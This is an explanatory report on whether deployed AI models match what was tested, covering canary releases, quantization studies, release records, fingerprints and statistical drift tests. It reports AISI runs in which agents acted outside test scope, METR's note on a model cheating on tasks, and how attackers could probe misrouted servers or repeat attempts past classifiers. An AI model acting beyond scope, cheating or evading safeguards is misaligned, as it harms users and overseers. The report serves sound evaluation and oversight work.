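The most effective way to find a fault in a small slice of traffic is to measure that slice separately. Software companies do this with canary releases. They send a new version to a small part of the service (the canary), compare that part with the rest (the control), and extend the release only if the canary does no worse.

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide to running large services, gives an example in which a new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests. The overall error rate is 1%, which engineers might mistake for ordinary noise, but the 20% is obvious once they separate the results by version. Similarly, Anthropic could have detected a three-point fall in August 2025 by comparing about 2,900 answers from the misrouted group with 2,900 from correctly routed requests, if it had known to make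 that comparison.

Google recommends starting with a very small canary and enlarging it in stages. It advises against comparing the whole service before and after a change, because usage varies over time, for example between weekdays and weekends. It also advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results.

Anthropic already used canary groups in 2025, but they did not catch the faults. Anthropic does not explain why in its reports, but two limits of the method are relevant. Conventional canary monitoring mostly tracks crashes, slow responses and error codes, and a language model's bad answer is still returned as a successful response. A canary trial must also run long enough for the conditions that trigger a fault to occur. The caching bug appeared only after a user had been away for more than an hour, so a half-hour trial could not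 have revealed it.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously "on true production systems", where they would also cover faults in routing, and to build better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

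In 2026 Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code. It said it would test every change to Claude Code's system prompt with a broad set of evaluations on each model, and continue to test the effect of individual lines. For any change that might reduce intelligence, it promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before the company extends or finalises it.

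The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, so an evaluation that sent its questions directly to the API would have missed them even if it ran all day. They therefore do not show that Anthropic broke its promise of continuous evaluations. To find the caching bug, a test would have had to open a session in the public version of Claude Code, wait more than an hour and then carry on working. Neither report gives the results of the continuous evaluations or the size of fall that would stop a release, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive the new checks are.

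### How far the lessons apply to safety

The faults were in parts of the system that also affect safety. A refusal often begins with a recognisable word or two. If software drops the most probable first token, the model may refuse in other words, or it may start to comply. A 100-word limit could leave no room for a warning. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning may no longer have its reason for not deleting a folder, although it would still have the user's instructions. Anthropic reports no such cases, but these possibilities are reason enough not to assume that the refusal rate stays the same because the weights do.

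The size of a fall in quality does not indicate how far safety fell, if at all. For example, a stray Thai character in a refusal does not stop it from being a refusal. A safeguard classifier could block a harmful answer even when the main model's token selection is faulty, while another fault might disable the classifier without affecting coding scores. The two reports therefore do not show whether Claude became less safe in those weeks, and Anthropic published no safety results for the affected configurations.

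A change in safety is harder to detect because the failures that matter are rarer. If a fault doubles the rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.2%, the formula above requires about 23,500 answers from each configuration. If the fault doubles the rate on only 0.8% of requests, the formula requires about 250 million from each.

User complaints are also less likely to reveal safety failures than other changes in behaviour. Complaints prompted both of Anthropic's investigations, and the company credits users' examples with helping it find the causes. But somebody who asks for instructions for a weapon and gets them has no reason to complain, and many users liked the behaviour that made the April 2025 update to GPT-4o unsafe.

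A canary release finds faults by exposing real users to a new version, so it is less suitable for the gravest harms. A company can accept giving 5% of customers worse code for an hour, but not giving even one user usable weapon instructions. To check for such harms, testers can send their own harmful requests through the live service, covering each server pool and each public version of the program, and keep the answers away from users.

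Averages are especially misleading when someone is looking for a weak point. If the servers that received misrouted requests in August 2025 had also refused fewer harmful requests, an attacker could have found them by trying repeatedly. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, opening 100 separate conversations would have given the attacker about a 55% chance of reaching one of those servers. Sticky routing would then probably have kept the attacker there.

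## Tested in one form and released in another: compressed models, disabled safeguards and Llama 4

A test result may not apply to a released system even before anyone updates it. Developers may test a model at full numerical precision even though many users will run a compressed copy. Testers may switch off safeguards that are on in the product. In April 2025 Meta advertised a leaderboard score for a version of Llama 4 that it did not release.

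### How quantization changes a model

A large model usually comes out of training with 16 bits for each weight. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a small set of allowed values, which take fewer bits to store. In the simplest scheme, which Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, uses to analyse the effect, the gap between allowed values is

δ = 2A / 2ᵇ,

where the weights lie between −A and A, and b is the number of bits. Rounding moves a weight by at most δ/2, and each bit removed doubles the gap.

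Suppose A is 0.8 and b is 4. Then there are 16 allowed values, 0.1 apart, so the weights 0.34, −0.16, 0.04 and −0.18 are rounded to 0.3, −0.2, 0.0 and −0.2. Suppose the model adds these four weights to get a score and refuses a request if the score is above zero. The original weights add up to 0.04, so the model refuses, but the rounded weights add up to −0.1, so it complies. If the original score had been 0.5, rounding could not have reversed the decision, because four rounding errors of at most 0.05 each add up to at most 0.2.

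Real models have billions of weights, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. Some quantization methods also use sample text to identify which weights to preserve most accurately. But rounding still tends to reverse close decisions first, and Ferrara thinks this explains why some safety properties survive it better than others. Training directly rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, so those decisions are rarely close. Models get much less direct training in not volunteering stereotypes. The sample text is also mostly code and chat, so it doesn't lead the method to protect the weights that suppress bias. Ferrara says this explanation fits his data but doesn't claim to have proved it.

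Quantization is popular because it saves memory. The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 18 gigabytes at just over 5 bits per weight.

### Ferrara's tests of compressed models

Ferrara mainly tested Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, in versions ranging from 16 bits per weight down to about one. He calculated the actual bits per weight from each file because the labels are unreliable. The "4-bit" version, for example, had 5.24 bits per weight, since some parts of the model stay at higher precision. He repeated some of the tests on Gemma-4-31B and five smaller models.

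Three of the tests gave these results for Qwen3.6-27B, with its optional reasoning step switched off for the open-ended questions:

| Measure | 16 bits | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses directly harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Chooses the unbiased multiple-choice answer | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Open-ended answer contains a stereotype, according to Claude Sonnet 5 | Not tested | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
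| Open-ended answer contains a stereotype, according to Qwen3-8B | Not tested | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

The open-ended test used 320 prompts in eight languages. In one prompt, a user planning workshops in Lisbon and Havana asks whether to enforce a strict schedule in each city. Another model judged whether the answer endorsed a stereotype. Ferrara trusts the independent judge more than Qwen3-8B, which comes from the same family as the model under test.

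Ferrara is confident that the model introduces stereotypes in about a quarter of open-ended answers, even though it does well on refusals and multiple-choice questions. He is much less sure that compression makes this worse. The rate nearly doubles with compression when Qwen3-8B scores the answers but stays roughly flat when Claude Sonnet 5 scores them, so he calls the trend provisional.

A bigger problem is that Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the 16-bit model, so the table cannot show that quantization caused any of the stereotypes. The original model may produce them just as often. This test alone cannot support his abstract's claim that increased bias is the "principal side effect" of quantization. A separate benchmark gives better evidence of a trend, though it also lacks a 16-bit baseline. According to the independent judge, the rate of biased text rose from 13.5% in the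 5.24-bit version to 23.0% in the 2.79-bit version, and Qwen3-8B also recorded a rise.

The overall level is uncertain too. Ferrara had an independent judge rate the severity of 48 one-bit answers that Qwen3-8B had marked as endorsing a stereotype. The judge found no biased content in ten of them and rated 33 as real endorsements. One of those 33 was a line the user had requested for a speech, thanking colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador for their dedication.

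The study does show that a good refusal score is not evidence about bias in open-ended answers. That would be true even if compression had no effect.

### When refusals fall and quality does not

Other research has found large drops in refusal rates when smaller models are compressed. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether developers could skip safety tests on a compressed model if it still wrote good answers. The study covered 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the quality score fell by less than two points or rose, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points.

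Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of 4-bit quantization, and Kadadekar tested only 11 such versions. None of the nine was a version with a nominal precision of four bits or more in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers, and all nine classifications stayed the same. Kadadekar limits his conclusion to small and mid-sized models and single-turn English prompts, which may be why his results differ so much from Ferrara's, where refusal scores stayed flat on a 27-billion-parameter model.

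Compression does not always make a model less safe. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma-7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of prompts at full precision, 93.7% after compression with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ. With a third method, SmoothQuant, 99.8% of its answers were invalid. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 6.9% to zero, so a tester who counted only unsafe answers would have missed that the model no longer worked.

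A model damaged by compression can also look more dangerous than it is. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found in *Jagged Robustness* that Qwen3-1.7B's measured compliance with harmful requests rose from 57% to 78% when the model was compressed to 4 bits. But the share of repetitive, incoherent answers rose from 3% to 42%, so some of the apparent compliance was probably useless text.

Their larger model, Qwen3-4B, remained coherent, and its results show why "4-bit" doesn't describe a compressed model well enough. It complied with 14.7% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 13.3% at 8 bits, 19.0% with plain 4-bit rounding and 11.0% with AWQ, which also uses 4 bits. Each figure comes from 300 prompts. The rise from 14.7% to 19.0% could easily be chance. By the formula used earlier for regressions, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,170 prompts per version. The gap between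 the two 4-bit versions is harder to attribute to chance, as is the rise in compliance with requests to deceive, from 42.7% at 16 bits to 53.7% with plain 4-bit rounding. The plain-rounding version followed ordinary explicit instructions almost as well as the original.

A host can also make a model lose refusals without changing its weights, so a hash of the weights would not reveal the problem. While a model writes an answer, the serving software keeps intermediate results for the earlier text in a key-value cache, and hosts sometimes quantize this cache to save memory. Xu and Kumarappan (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. They found no bit width that was safe for every model.

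### Tests with the safeguards switched off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity evaluation of seven models over 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguard classifiers for cyber misuse. An agent acted outside the scope of the test in ten runs: nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

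Both developers replied that the tested set-up was not the released product. OpenAI told Scientific American that the tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use" (*AI agents went rogue again*). According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, Anthropic said that the set-up did not match its standard production models and that the normal safety layers were off. AISI had already made the same point in its report, adding that it could not say how likely such behaviour was in other settings.

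The replies are correct, but they do not show that the product would have behaved acceptably. Let u be the share of runs in which an unprotected agent attempts something harmful, and m the share of those attempts that the safeguards would miss. If the agent makes one attempt per run and the safeguards do not otherwise change its behaviour, the protected system fails in a share

u × m

of runs. For Mythos 5, AISI's test puts u at about 21% on these particular tasks. It provides no estimate of m, because the classifiers were off. If the classifiers missed one attempt in 100, the protected system would fail in about 0.2% of runs. If they missed half, it would fail in about 10%.

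The value of m must be measured on attempts of the same kind. A classifier that reliably blocks users who ask for help with an attack may do worse when the user asks for something harmless and the agent chooses the harmful step itself. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a miss. If a classifier misses 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of an agent's 20 independent attempts gets through is 64%.

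Even u is specific to the set-up. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the scope when the instructions were correct. The runs were also not fully independent of one another, so the 21% should not be read as a general rate for Mythos 5 without safeguards.

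Testing a model without its safeguards is still useful because it shows how the model would behave if an attacker bypassed the classifiers or an operator misconfigured them. It can also reveal a tendency that the classifiers would hide from testers. And some people use models with fewer protections. AISI warns that harm may arise when agents work inside AI companies or for outsiders with privileged access. For those users, the unprotected model may be close to the deployed configuration.

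To learn how the public product behaves, testers would have to run the same tasks with the safeguards on, preferably in a sealed environment. Comparing these runs with those done with the safeguards off would also show how much of the safety came from the model and how much from the classifiers. Even 122 independent runs without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 2.4%.

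Some evaluators already report which forms of a model they tested. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, states that OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint (saved version) of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without guardrails. METR also warns that the prompts in its test software may have affected how often the model cheated on tasks.

### Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard

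LMArena is a website that ranks models by the votes of people who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Meta's April 2025 release announcement for the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* confirms the ranking and notes that the downloadable version was different.

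Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and part of its success came from how its answers were presented. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that this version dropped to fifth place when LMArena corrected for features such as answer length and formatting.

LMArena then ranked the released model, which was in 32nd place on 11 April according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The article itself confirms that the model ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models. The ranks do not show how large the gap in votes was, since neighbouring models on a crowded leaderboard can have similar scores. But a few days of new entries are unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places.

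Meta had disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental version, so a careful reader could have known that it might not apply to the downloadable version. Many people would still have taken the score as a result for Llama 4 Maverick, because both versions had that name. LMArena promised to update its policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations" (Willison, 2025).

The leaderboard measures voters' preferences rather than safety, but a developer could make the same substitution in a safety test. The Llama 4 substitution was discovered within days because Meta had published the weights of the released version, so anyone could test it. If Meta had offered the model only through its own service, outsiders would have found it harder to show that there were two versions.

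### Stating the form, and testing or arguing for the others

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes that regulators require every evaluation to name the precision and configuration tested. It rightly calls this a small and cheap demand. A usable statement might read: "checkpoint of 3 June, AWQ at 4.9 measured bits per weight, 16-bit cache, reasoning off, system prompt version 12, cyber classifiers off, internet access on". From this, a reader could see at once that the result did not come from the public product.

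The number of bits in the statement should come from the file, not the label. Ferrara is wrong when he writes in his own essay that labels understate compression by a factor of three to 14. In his paper, that range is how much quantization shrinks a model, and the labels actually overstate compression, since the files hold 11% to 40% more bits than their names suggest. The statement should also include whether reasoning was on, because reasoning roughly halved the stereotype rate for Qwen3.6-27B, as scored by Qwen3-8B, but made little difference for Gemma.

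Covering every released form takes more work. A model offered at three precisions, with two safeguard settings and two sets of tools, has 12 forms. A developer can repeat the safety tests on each form or give evidence that the results for one form also hold for another.

Good evidence for a compressed copy would be a comparison with the original on the same safety prompts, with enough prompts to detect the smallest loss that matters. Kadadekar's results show that general quality scores cannot replace this comparison, and the Qwen3-4B results show that a test of one 4-bit version does not cover another. For a system with safeguards, the developer needs to measure how often they miss the kind of attempt in question. A version with different training, such as Meta's experimental Maverick, needs its own tests because the tuning could have changed any of its behaviours.

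The original developer of an open-weight model often cannot do this work, because other people make and publish the compressed copies. The publisher or host of a copy knows which compression method it used and can run the tests before release. Customers usually depend on the publisher or host to disclose the precision, unless they can detect a compressed substitute from its answers. An auditor who signed the hash of the original weights would have to test and sign the compressed file separately.

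## Version labels and release records: OpenAI's dated models and system fingerprints

Customers depend on information the provider publishes to judge whether a hosted model still matches the version somebody tested. This information consists of version names, change logs, retirement notices and, in OpenAI's older API, a label that comes with each answer.

### What a version name promises

An alias suits people who want the newest model, but it is a poor way to identify a model in a test report because the model behind it can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the alias chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. OpenAI also changed the rule for choosing the model, from the newest Instant model in ChatGPT in June to the newest model that ChatGPT offered to Plus and Pro subscribers in August. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. It also calls chat-latest a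 "snapshot", which is confusing because it usually uses that word for a version that stays fixed.

Recording the name of the model behind an alias may not show which version was running. On 28 May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing its name.

OpenAI's *API Overview* warns that a prompt may work differently on the next snapshot, and advises developers to pin a version and run their own evaluations. Pinned versions used to be marked by a date. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page, for example, lists the alias gpt-4.1 beside the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The *GPT-6 Astra* page, for a model released in September 2026, lists a single undated name, gpt-6-astra, and calls it the default snapshot. The page repeats OpenAI's promise of consistent behaviour but does not specify which layers of the configuration the company holds fixed.

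Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation. As a result, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version that will never point to a newer model. Anthropic describes confusion about this as common. It writes that it does not update the "weights or configuration" of an existing ID, but it also warns that the serving infrastructure can change, so "configuration" must mean much less than everything that shapes an answer. Anthropic tells customers that if a stable model starts behaving differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. This is helpful, but customers have no way to check it.

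Anthropic promised on an earlier page, *The next generation of Claude Models*, that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform. The routing fault of August 2025 affected Anthropic's own platform far more than Google's, so service could differ between platforms even when the snapshot was the same.

### Change logs and retirement notices

Change logs record some changes that model names don't show. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 3 February 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimizing its serving software, without changing the weights. On 13 March, OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told developers they didn't need to do anything. On 25 September, it fixed an image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them, and recommended that developers who use images rerun their evaluations.

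The September entry is a good example to follow because anyone who had tested how GPT-6 Sol handled harmful images on 23 September could see from it that they needed to repeat the test. However, it doesn't give the time of day, the size of the effect or a label that would let customers tell which of their old answers came before the fix. The February entry gives an assurance only about the weights, but new serving software can also change the answers.

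Some changes affect customers even when their requests stay the same. On 30 July OpenAI replaced its Priority Processing service with Fast mode, and requests tagged "priority" moved to it automatically. According to OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for the older API, the service tier reported with an answer may differ from the one requested. A customer's log should therefore record both the settings sent and those returned.

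Once OpenAI retires a model, outside researchers can't test it or repeat earlier tests unless they arrange continued access, even if they know exactly which version those tests covered. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI scheduled gpt-5-2025-08-07 to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. The notice periods have an exception for safety concerns, so a model that OpenAI withdraws as unsafe could disappear fastest, just when investigators most want to examine it.

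### What Ristea and Mavroudis measured

OpenAI defines its system_fingerprint field as representing "the backend configuration that the model runs with", which could supply detail that vague model names leave out. Developers can use it with a seed, a number that makes the random choice of tokens as repeatable as possible, to notice backend changes that might affect repeatability. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not have it. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through the Responses API, so a tool-using agent built on it gets no fingerprint.

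Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints from 11 March to 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in batches of 100, about two batches a day for each name. They deliberately varied only the time of the requests. Every request used the same prompt, seed and token limit, with temperature at zero, and came from one US account at a stable data-centre address.

| Model name | Type | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
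|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

The last column puts a limit on how often two answers match. If fingerprint i has share pᵢ, two answers drawn at random from the same row have the same fingerprint with probability

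Σ pᵢ² ≤ max pᵢ.

That figure is at most 18.8% for gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the steadiest name, and at most 7.2% for gpt-4.1. A tester who saved the fingerprint of one answer would usually see a different one on the next answer drawn from the two months. Retesting whenever the fingerprint changed would therefore be unworkable.

Each alias shared most of its fingerprint values with one snapshot. Of the 137 values for gpt-4o, 121 also appeared under gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is 88% of the alias's values and 94% of the snapshot's. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which listed the alias as pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. The alias shared no values with the November 2024 snapshot, so an alias does not necessarily point to the newest version. The gpt-4.1 alias shared 156 values with its April 2025 snapshot, which is 70% of the alias's values and 96% of the snapshot's.

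The remaining 67 fingerprints appeared under gpt-4.1 but never under its snapshot. The alias may sometimes have led to another model, or the fingerprints may have come from rare server set-ups that happened to turn up in only one sample, or from a wider pool of servers for the alias. The overlap figures count distinct fingerprints, not answers, so they do not measure how much of the alias's traffic the 67 account for.

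### From a changed fingerprint to a changed model

Ristea and Mavroudis attribute the variation to OpenAI's side because everything on the customer's side stayed the same, which is a sound inference. They also conclude that system_fingerprint cannot serve as a stable reference for test results, which the table amply supports.

The data do not support the further claim that the pinned models changed. Ristea and Mavroudis list the type of chip, the version of the serving software and the weights as possible sources of variation in the fingerprint, and OpenAI does not publish which of these it reflects. One fixed set of weights running on dozens of server set-ups could produce the same table. OpenAI may therefore have kept its promise about snapshots throughout the two months, at least for the weights.

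All the requests under one name used the same prompt and seed, so a researcher could check whether replies with different fingerprints differ more than replies with the same one. Ristea and Mavroudis report no such comparison. A single prompt would be a weak test anyway, and a set of harmful requests would be more relevant to safety.

They write that fingerprints both "rotate and drift", meaning that several are in use at once and the set changes over time. Their published totals don't distinguish rotation from drift. If the 37 fingerprints of gpt-4o-2024-05-13 were all in use from March to May, an auditor could list them and treat a 38th as a warning. If new ones replaced old ones every few days, the list would soon be useless. Counts for each batch of 100 would show which pattern occurred.

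The fingerprint carries some information about the model. The August and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o had no fingerprint in common, which would be surprising if the label described only hardware and software that all models share. During the study, a customer could probably have used the fingerprint to notice that the alias had moved from one snapshot to the other. But a constant fingerprint would not have shown that the whole service was unchanged, because OpenAI's definition doesn't indicate that a new safety filter would change the fingerprint.

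### What a release record would have to hold

The 223 fingerprints would not matter much if each one were linked to a description of its configuration. A sufficient release record would give the hash of the model, the versions of the prompt and filters, the sampling settings, the serving software and hardware, and the safety tests with their results. It would also state when the release was in service and for which users.

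In a hypothetical case, a provider adds a request for shorter answers to its system prompt on 10 June and changes nothing else.

| Field | Release 41 | Release 42 |
|---|---|---|
| In service | All users from 1 June, 08:00 | First users from 10 June, 09:00; all users by 13:00 |
| Model | Hash a91f, 8-bit weights | Same |
| System prompt | Version 12, hash 03bc | Version 13, hash 77d2 |
| Safeguard classifier | Version 5, blocks scores above 0.80 | Same |
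| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, medium reasoning effort | Same |
| Tools and retrieval | Search tool version 3, no document index | Same |
| Runtime | Serving software 5e10, one type of GPU | Same |
| Evaluation suite | Refusal test version 4, 1,000 harmful requests | Same |
| Result | 980 refused | 968 refused |

The model's hash is the same in both columns, so a record of the weights alone would not have shown the change. The provider must also leave the result for release 42 blank until it reruns the test, because the 980 was measured on a different configuration and may not hold for this one.

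Suppose the new test shows that 20 requests went from refusal to compliance and eight went the other way. If the prompt had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The provider might accept the refusal rate, which is still 96.8%, but the 20 new failures are worth examining. Suppose that in those responses the model now skips warnings and goes straight to the instructions. The provider restores prompt version 12 on 12 June and calls the result release 43. Every component hash and setting matches release 41, so the earlier test result applies again without a new test. A similar record for GPT-4o would have shown whether the April 2025 rollback restored exactly the earlier service.

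At 11:00 on 10 June both releases were answering users. The record shows what was available then but not which release handled a given request, so each answer also needs to carry its release number. OpenAI already returns an ID for every request and recommends that developers save it for troubleshooting. An investigator could use such an ID to find the release if the company had logged which release handled the request and was willing to share that information.

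A provider could keep its system prompt secret by publishing only a hash of it and showing the text to an auditor, who would check that the two match. A large service could list several approved runtimes in one record, with a test comparing each to the one used in the main evaluation. Otherwise, routine movement between machines would produce hundreds of nearly identical records. The record would still be the provider's own account of what it ran, and proving to outsiders that the servers matched it would require something like hardware attestation.

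### Bills of materials and signatures

If the record is machine-readable, software can check it before each release. CycloneDX is a standard format for a software bill of materials, which is a list of a program's components, and it has a variant for machine learning. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes using CycloneDX 1.6 to describe a model that an organisation is about to adopt.

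In their design a model's bill of materials contains six kinds of claim:

- its name, version and hash, and optionally who signed it
- the file format
- whether the files contain executable code
- the results of malware scans
- a summary of evaluations
- the permissions the model needs, such as network access

A checkpoint called a promotion gate reads these claims, verifies any signatures and scans the files. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the reasons. In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model until somebody repackages it safely or supplies evidence of where it came from.

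They sign with Sigstore, a set of software-signing tools. The signature covers claims tied to the file's hash instead of its name, so nobody can attach a good report to a different file by giving it the same name. A report on "GPT-4o" has this weakness because it identifies the model only by name.

This position paper plans experiments but reports no results, so it is not yet known how many bad models the gate would catch or how often it would delay good ones. The design also does not cover hosted services. Its list of release claims omits system prompts, safeguard classifiers and sampling settings, and the evaluations it mentions are basic checks. A provider could extend the approach, and a gate that checked the full record would have held back release 42 until the missing test result arrived.

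Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off. A model with a valid signature and a matching hash can still contain a backdoor introduced during training, before anyone computed the hash.

### Keeping a copy for later tests

Even a perfect record lacks results for tests that nobody thought to run at the time. A researcher would need the model itself, for example, to measure how sycophantic the withdrawn April 2025 version of GPT-4o was.

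Escrow would make this possible. For each release, the provider would deposit a copy of the model with an independent custodian, who would check its hash against the release record. The terms would set in advance when the copy could be opened, such as after a serious incident, or once opening it would add little risk because freely available models had overtaken it on every dangerous ability. Investigators could then run new tests on the old version and compare the results with the provider's claims.

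An escrowed copy would have to include the prompts, filters and serving software as well as the weights. Storage is a minor problem, since a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight, but keeping the copy runnable is harder. The compiler bug that affected Claude in August 2025 appeared only on particular chips with particular batch sizes, and it might never appear in a copy running on different hardware. An agent's behaviour may also depend on websites that have since changed. Escrow is therefore better suited to measuring general tendencies, such as how often the model refuses requests, than to reproducing one bad answer.

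Security is the most serious objection. Each additional copy of a frontier model is another target for thieves, and a custodian holding copies from several companies would be especially attractive to them. A provider could instead keep the copy on its own premises and deposit only the hash with an outside party. Investigators would check the copy against the hash, then test it on the provider's premises. This exposes the weights less, but the provider could lose or delete the copy, and the hash would then prove only that the copy had existed.

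## Testing whether an API still serves the claimed model

Customers of a hosted model can't inspect its files, but they can check its answers without relying on the provider's records. If the service still runs the tested configuration, new answers to a fixed set of prompts should follow the same pattern as answers saved on the day of the test. With an open-weight model, customers can also compare the host's answers with those of a copy they run themselves.

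### A small example of a two-sample test

Language models choose tokens partly by chance, so two different answers to one prompt do not show that anything changed. A tester has to compare two sets of answers with a two-sample test, which checks whether both sets come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer had the same probability in both.

Suppose a tester asks a model to name a colour, ten times on 1 June and ten times on 1 July. The model answers "blue" nine times in June and three times in July. To see how often luck alone would produce such a gap, the tester can write the 20 answers on cards, shuffle them and deal two piles of ten. The piles differ by six or more blues in only about 2% of deals, so luck is an unlikely explanation. This is a permutation test, which computers run by shuffling the data many times.

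If the model had answered "blue" seven times in July, a gap at least that large would appear by luck in 58% of deals, so the tester could not conclude that the model had changed. Its real chance of saying "blue" might still have fallen from 90% to 70%, but ten answers are too few to tell.

The false-alarm rate of a test is how often it reports a change when there is none, and testers usually set it at 5% or 1%. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real change of a given kind. Paragraphs are harder to compare than one-word answers, such as colours, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Every practical method therefore first reduces each answer to something simpler.

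### Word counts and other features of the text

The method that needs the least access uses only the text of the answers. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had five older OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They then measured features of each text, such as its length, its sentiment and the variety of its vocabulary, and compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The statistic is

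D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) is the share of texts in the first sample that score x or less on the feature, and F₂(x) is the same share in the second sample. If 60% of the old texts and 45% of the new ones have at most 150 words, then D is at least 0.15.

Plain word counts separated the models as well as the more elaborate features did. Some features worked poorly, and the number of common verbs was unreliable at every sample size.

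A provider might switch models while a tester is still collecting answers, so Dima and colleagues also compared mixtures of text from two models. With 11,000 texts in each sample, comparing word counts detected a three-point difference in the mixture 97% of the time, but never a two-point difference. With 22,000 texts, it detected a two-point difference 84% of the time, but never a one-point difference. These sharp drops suggest that the paired samples shared most of their texts, so the detection rate would probably fall more gradually with two fresh samples.

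If a share s of the texts moves from the old model to the new one, the statistic D is s times its value for a complete switch, so it cannot exceed s. The 5% threshold for two samples of n texts each is roughly 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.013 for 22,000 texts. With samples of that size, no feature could reliably reveal a 1% change. To detect a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, a tester would need at least 58,000 texts in each sample.

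The method did better on a hidden change to the system prompt. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write three sets of 3,000 book reviews. For one set, they added a line to the system prompt that called the model the "darkest and saddest LLM ever" and told the model to ignore that line. Individual reviews looked normal, but average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. A line calling the model the "brightest and happiest" also lowered it, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but the shift in sentiment could not have revealed what the added line said.

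### Comparing answers token by token

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the two-sample problem in the form that later work has adopted. They compare whole answers with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

M = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)].

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference model to the same prompt, q and q′ are two answers from the API, and E is an average. k measures how similar two answers are. In the version that worked best, k counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If the API serves the reference model, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source, and M is close to zero.

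Suppose the reference model returns "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the API returns "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two reference answers agree in two positions, and so do the two API answers. A reference answer and an API answer agree in half a position on average. Without rescaling, M is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5, or 3. A permutation test then estimates how often M would be at least that high if the answers were shuffled between the two sources.

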